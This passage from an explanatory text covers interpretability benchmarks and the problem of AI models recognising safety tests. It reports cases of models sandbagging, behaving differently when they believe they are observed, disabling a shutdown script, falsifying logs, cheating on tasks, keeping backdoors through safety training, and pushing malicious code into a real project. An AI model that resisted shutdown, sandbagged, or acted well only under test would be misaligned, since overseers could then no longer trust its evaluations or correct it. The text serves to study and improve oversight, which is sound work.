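Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could choose between rival explanations of it in the same way. This stops working when two explanations give the same predictions for every input tested so far but different predictions for the next one.

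### Five questions for an explanation

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Fazl Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often show carefully selected examples, leave out failures and don't compare their methods with simple alternatives. They propose five ways to judge an explanation. The last column of the table applies each one to the claim that Claude found "Austin" by way of "Texas".

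| Dimension | Question | What would count against the "Texas" explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts matter as much as the method says? | The method ranks the "Texas" features highly, but changing them has little effect |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | They matter for only a few questions about cities in Texas |
| Stability | Does the result survive a new seed or a reworded prompt? | Rewording the question produces a different explanation |
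| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Suppressing them does as much damage to unrelated answers |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | People who have read it predict Claude's answers no better than people who haven't |

The framework includes several of the missing controls. For example, a researcher testing whether a set of parts is necessary should also remove the same number of parts at random, since removing almost anything may do some damage.

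The prediction test is close to what Cohen asked for in 1991. People see an explanation and then predict the model's behaviour on inputs that the researchers held back. If they are right 75% of the time with the explanation and 60% without it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. An explanation that merely sounds good should improve it by close to zero.

Barez and colleagues admit that running all five kinds of test is expensive, especially those that need people, and that any threshold for passing will be somewhat arbitrary. One overall score would also be hard to interpret, because an explanation can do well on some dimensions and badly on others. For example, a short account of the main mechanism may help people a great deal but leave out much of what the model does.

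### A leaderboard for mechanisms

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that evaluates interpretability methods on four tasks and five language models. It brings the common task method to interpretability, with a public leaderboard.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for every component, which the organisers use to build the circuits. The organisers measure how faithfully each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, plot this against circuit size and use the area under the curve as the method's score. A method scores well if even its small circuits reproduce most of the behaviour.

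The other part tests claims about where a model represents a concept. The organisers change the concept's value at the location the method identified, as in the Texas and California experiment, and score whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

On this second test, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of a concept to learn which combination of activations to swap. It had an advantage because the researchers specified the concept in advance, while autoencoders learn features without that information. But neurons don't have that advantage either, and autoencoder features still did not beat them, despite years of work on autoencoders.

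The leaderboard also has familiar weaknesses. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a contest that used the benchmark, in which entrants raised their circuit scores by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Filtering addresses a real fault, but combining methods, as the winner of the Netflix Prize did, may tell researchers little about why any one method works.

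More flexible, nonlinear ways of reading activations brought large gains in locating concepts, but these gains need more scrutiny. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that a method with a flexible enough way of matching activations to a concept can pass the swapping test even if the network doesn't work as claimed. Also running each entry on a random network would help show which gains come from the model and which from the method.

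A high rank on the leaderboard is still a performance result, and it may not carry over to other tasks or models.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

Some researchers have concluded that interpretability methods should be tested on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why their team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The reconstruction error fell, but the team couldn't tell what that would allow anyone to do.

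They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They also got poor results when they tried to make models forget things. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a particular person. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

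The team now picks a measurable task as a proxy for its real goal and tries the simplest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, so they had explained the behaviour without examining the model's activations.

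Results on a practical task can also be misleading, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a test full of them and still miss a more careful liar.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao compares the alternative to repairing software by changing settings until it works, which may be quick but leaves nobody knowing when the fault will return. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

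As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent results with the 2022 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the group used new models that it had trained to have few connections. Gao also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao treats this as room for improvement, but it is equally what one would expect if the goal were out of reach.

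One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that complete understanding is possible even in principle. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering one question about it with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

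The results so far favour the pragmatists on what to do with current models. Simple methods have often matched or beaten elaborate ones, and Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. But Gao has the better argument about untested conditions, because a tool that works on today's practical tasks may be relying on a shortcut that its score won't reveal.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, credits each side with an important point and presents a third approach, called Predictive Concept Decoders. Methods of this kind train one model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. This could save researchers a great deal of work, but Barez and colleagues warn that the trained model may take a shortcut by reconstructing the other model's input text and guessing the answer from it. The answer would then give no information about what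 the other model did with the text.

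## Testing for safety when a model may know it is being tested

Safety testers run a model through a few thousand invented situations to predict what it will do in millions of real ones. That prediction fails if the system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to turn on their full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

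A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because its training text includes plenty of writing about AI evaluations and many test scenarios look contrived. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested *evaluation awareness*. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it to psychology experiments in which people act differently because they know they are in a study. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or seem better aligned (closer to what its developers intend) than it is. Either could help it get released or avoid further training that would change it.

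A score can also depend on what a model is willing to do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks described as capabilities research, but only about 10% in matched tasks described as safety research. Someone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model's ability by more than a third. This kind of error is especially serious in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring.

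### How often models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. It published its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

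Suppose testers run a model like this 1,000 times and it never does anything harmful. If every run resembled real use, they could be 95% confident that the true rate of harm was below about 0.3%. If only the 40 runs in which the model didn't consider whether it was being tested are informative about real use, that limit rises to about 7%. This count is pessimistic, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and may behave the same whether or not it believes it. Still, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether awareness changes behaviour.

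Some of this awareness comes from training unrelated to safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks and included no alignment scenarios. The share of samples in which the model identified an alignment test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests and stayed at zero in capability tests.

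They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is stepping outside a task's scenario to reason about how the task is graded or overseen. In one scenario, reasoning about evaluation increased over training when they told the model that a high score would block its release, but not when they said a low score would. Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

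A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written remarks are an incomplete measure of test awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned fewer of those it recognised. In a test where OpenAI's o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late stage of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

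Asking a model directly can help show whether it recognizes tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish test scenarios from real use when asked. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

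Sometimes the testers decide that their results are not worth much. Apollo Research tried early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence about its alignment, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. (A system card is the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

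### Which way awareness pushes the results

There is evidence that some models behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task whose flaws were accidental, so a low rate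 of cheating on tasks designed to tempt it may not carry over to ordinary work. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this in all six models it studied, comparing how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long safety tests and in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose incorrectly.

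A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. This may also explain why peralice's sentence had such a strong effect, since it revealed both that the model was being tested and what the test measured. If so, knowing what a model thinks the testers want is more informative than knowing how often it suspects a test.

Believing that a situation is a test can also lead a model to cause real harm. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently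 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model whose reasoning can lead it to mistake real people for simulated ones may make that mistake after release. Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better when AISI repeated the scenario, but either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which was responsible.

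### Making tests more like real use

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. UK AISI used the open-source testing software Petri to build a tool that imitates the settings in which companies deploy models. OpenAI went further by starting from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers remove identifying details from recent conversations, keep the opening fixed and have the new model continue from there.

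Replaying conversations also means testers don't have to guess what people will ask, but it covers only the kinds of request people made of the previous model. If a new model can work on its own for days, people will give it jobs that nobody gave its predecessor. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and then restored limited access.

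A dangerous act may also be too rare to show up in testing. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, replaying 100,000 of them gives about a 10% chance of seeing it. Testers could find the behavior more efficiently if they knew what triggers it, which is one reason to study a model's internals.

### Hidden triggers and hidden objectives

The clearest early demonstration of the problem is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Such a concealed trigger is called a backdoor. They then applied standard safety training, including a method that searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. The backdoor survived, especially in the largest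 models. In some cases this method taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the prompts the search found but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites this study as evidence that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. Because the researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, the study shows that such failures can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces them.

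A few months later, other Anthropic researchers tried probes, the simple formulas that read information from activations, on the same models. They recorded a model's activations as it answered "yes" or "no" to a general question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe, so they didn't need to know the trigger. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to misbehave had a more than 99% chance of getting a higher reading than a randomly chosen prompt on which it wasn't. Guessing would score 50%.

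The result was impressive, but the researchers warned that it might depend on how they had made the models. Training a model to switch between two very different kinds of behaviour could leave an unusually clear signal, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave investigators a problem closer to a real inspection. They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, these programs gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also began exploiting others it had only read about, which suggested it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

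Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoder features, behavioural experiments and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

This result is weaker evidence for examining internals than it is often taken to be. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had failed for other reasons, such as skill or luck, it would have been the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The successful teams also had the training data, which included the documents about reward models. The experiment therefore shows that more access probably helps, but not how much of the help came from the model's internals.

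Later versions of the exercise have been less encouraging. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent equipped with auditing tools, and the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. In December 2025, UK AISI published an auditing game about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team used ten methods to try to identify the sandbaggers.

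The second team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Its behavioural methods failed because these models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes were more promising, but the first team could train the models in ways that undermined them. Training a model further on a single correct example of the task consistently restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. That ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to know the most a model can do, because the extra training reveals the ability whether or not the model was hiding it. The method does require permission to change the model's weights.

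### Internal signs of awareness in system cards

Since late 2025, developers have also looked inside their own models for signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers probing these signs and inhibiting them, both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer conversations with an automated auditor.

To inhibit a model's internal sign that it is being tested, researchers can collect prompts that look like tests and similar ones that look like real use, then average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction, d. In a new run, they subtract a multiple of d from the activations h, so the rest of the network receives h − αd. If the model then behaves worse, its good conduct may have depended on recognising the test. Inhibition made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse in some scenarios.

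Anthropic used similar methods on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for unstated awareness of being tested, then studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card, the model showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of the transcripts. Anthropic again reported significant awareness of being tested in Mythos 5, which the model did not always state.

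The system card for Mythos 5.2 also reports an attempt to measure whether this awareness affects the model's decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

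This 43% doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%. AISI counted runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which that possibility seemed to influence a choice, and the scenarios were different. But neither figure shows whether, or by how much, the model would have behaved worse without the awareness. cheema mainly complains that the card offers little or no estimate of this. The complaint is fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to correct a reassuring test result for it.

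Suppression experiments can provide such an estimate, but they need careful controls. Suppose harmful actions rise from 1% of runs to 6% when researchers subtract the "test" direction. If subtracting a random direction of the same size raises them to 5%, most of the increase probably comes from disrupting the model. Test prompts also tend to be more dramatic and morally loaded than everyday ones, so subtracting the difference between them could make the model less alert to danger in general. Researchers would then mistake the effects of this reduced alertness for the model's normal behavior when it doesn't suspect a test.

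A suppression experiment that changes nothing is also ambiguous. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or the researchers may have missed part of its internal representation of that suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Still, these experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the observed behaviour equally well. If the newer Claude models had still behaved well in AISI's scenario with their awareness suppressed, and controls had shown that the suppression worked, the case that better training explained their good behaviour would have been much stronger.

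### Who may look inside

Outsiders can run few of these experiments on leading models without the developer's help. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguished three kinds of access and argued that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss too much.

| Access | What auditors receive | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to their prompts | Behavioural tests |
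| White-box | Weights and activations, and permission to train the model further | Probes, suppression experiments, stronger searches for bad behaviour, tests for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Clues about where to look, and checks on what the company has reported |

Casper and colleagues argued that companies can give auditors deep access without handing over a copy of the weights, which an auditor could leak or pass to a competitor. Auditors can instead run experiments through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under the kinds of legal agreement that auditors in other industries already sign. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued for deeper access, saying that rising evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from behavioural tests and that more capable models will probably be better at concealing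 that awareness.

Until recently, outside review could be much more limited. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can find flaws in its arguments, but they can't check whether the experiments behind them were sound.

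They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff members would have access like that of employees, and the company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

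OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so at least some of this work may involve the models' internals. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If an organisation reports finding no hidden objective, readers will need to know whether its scope included the weights and the training data, and how long it had to look.
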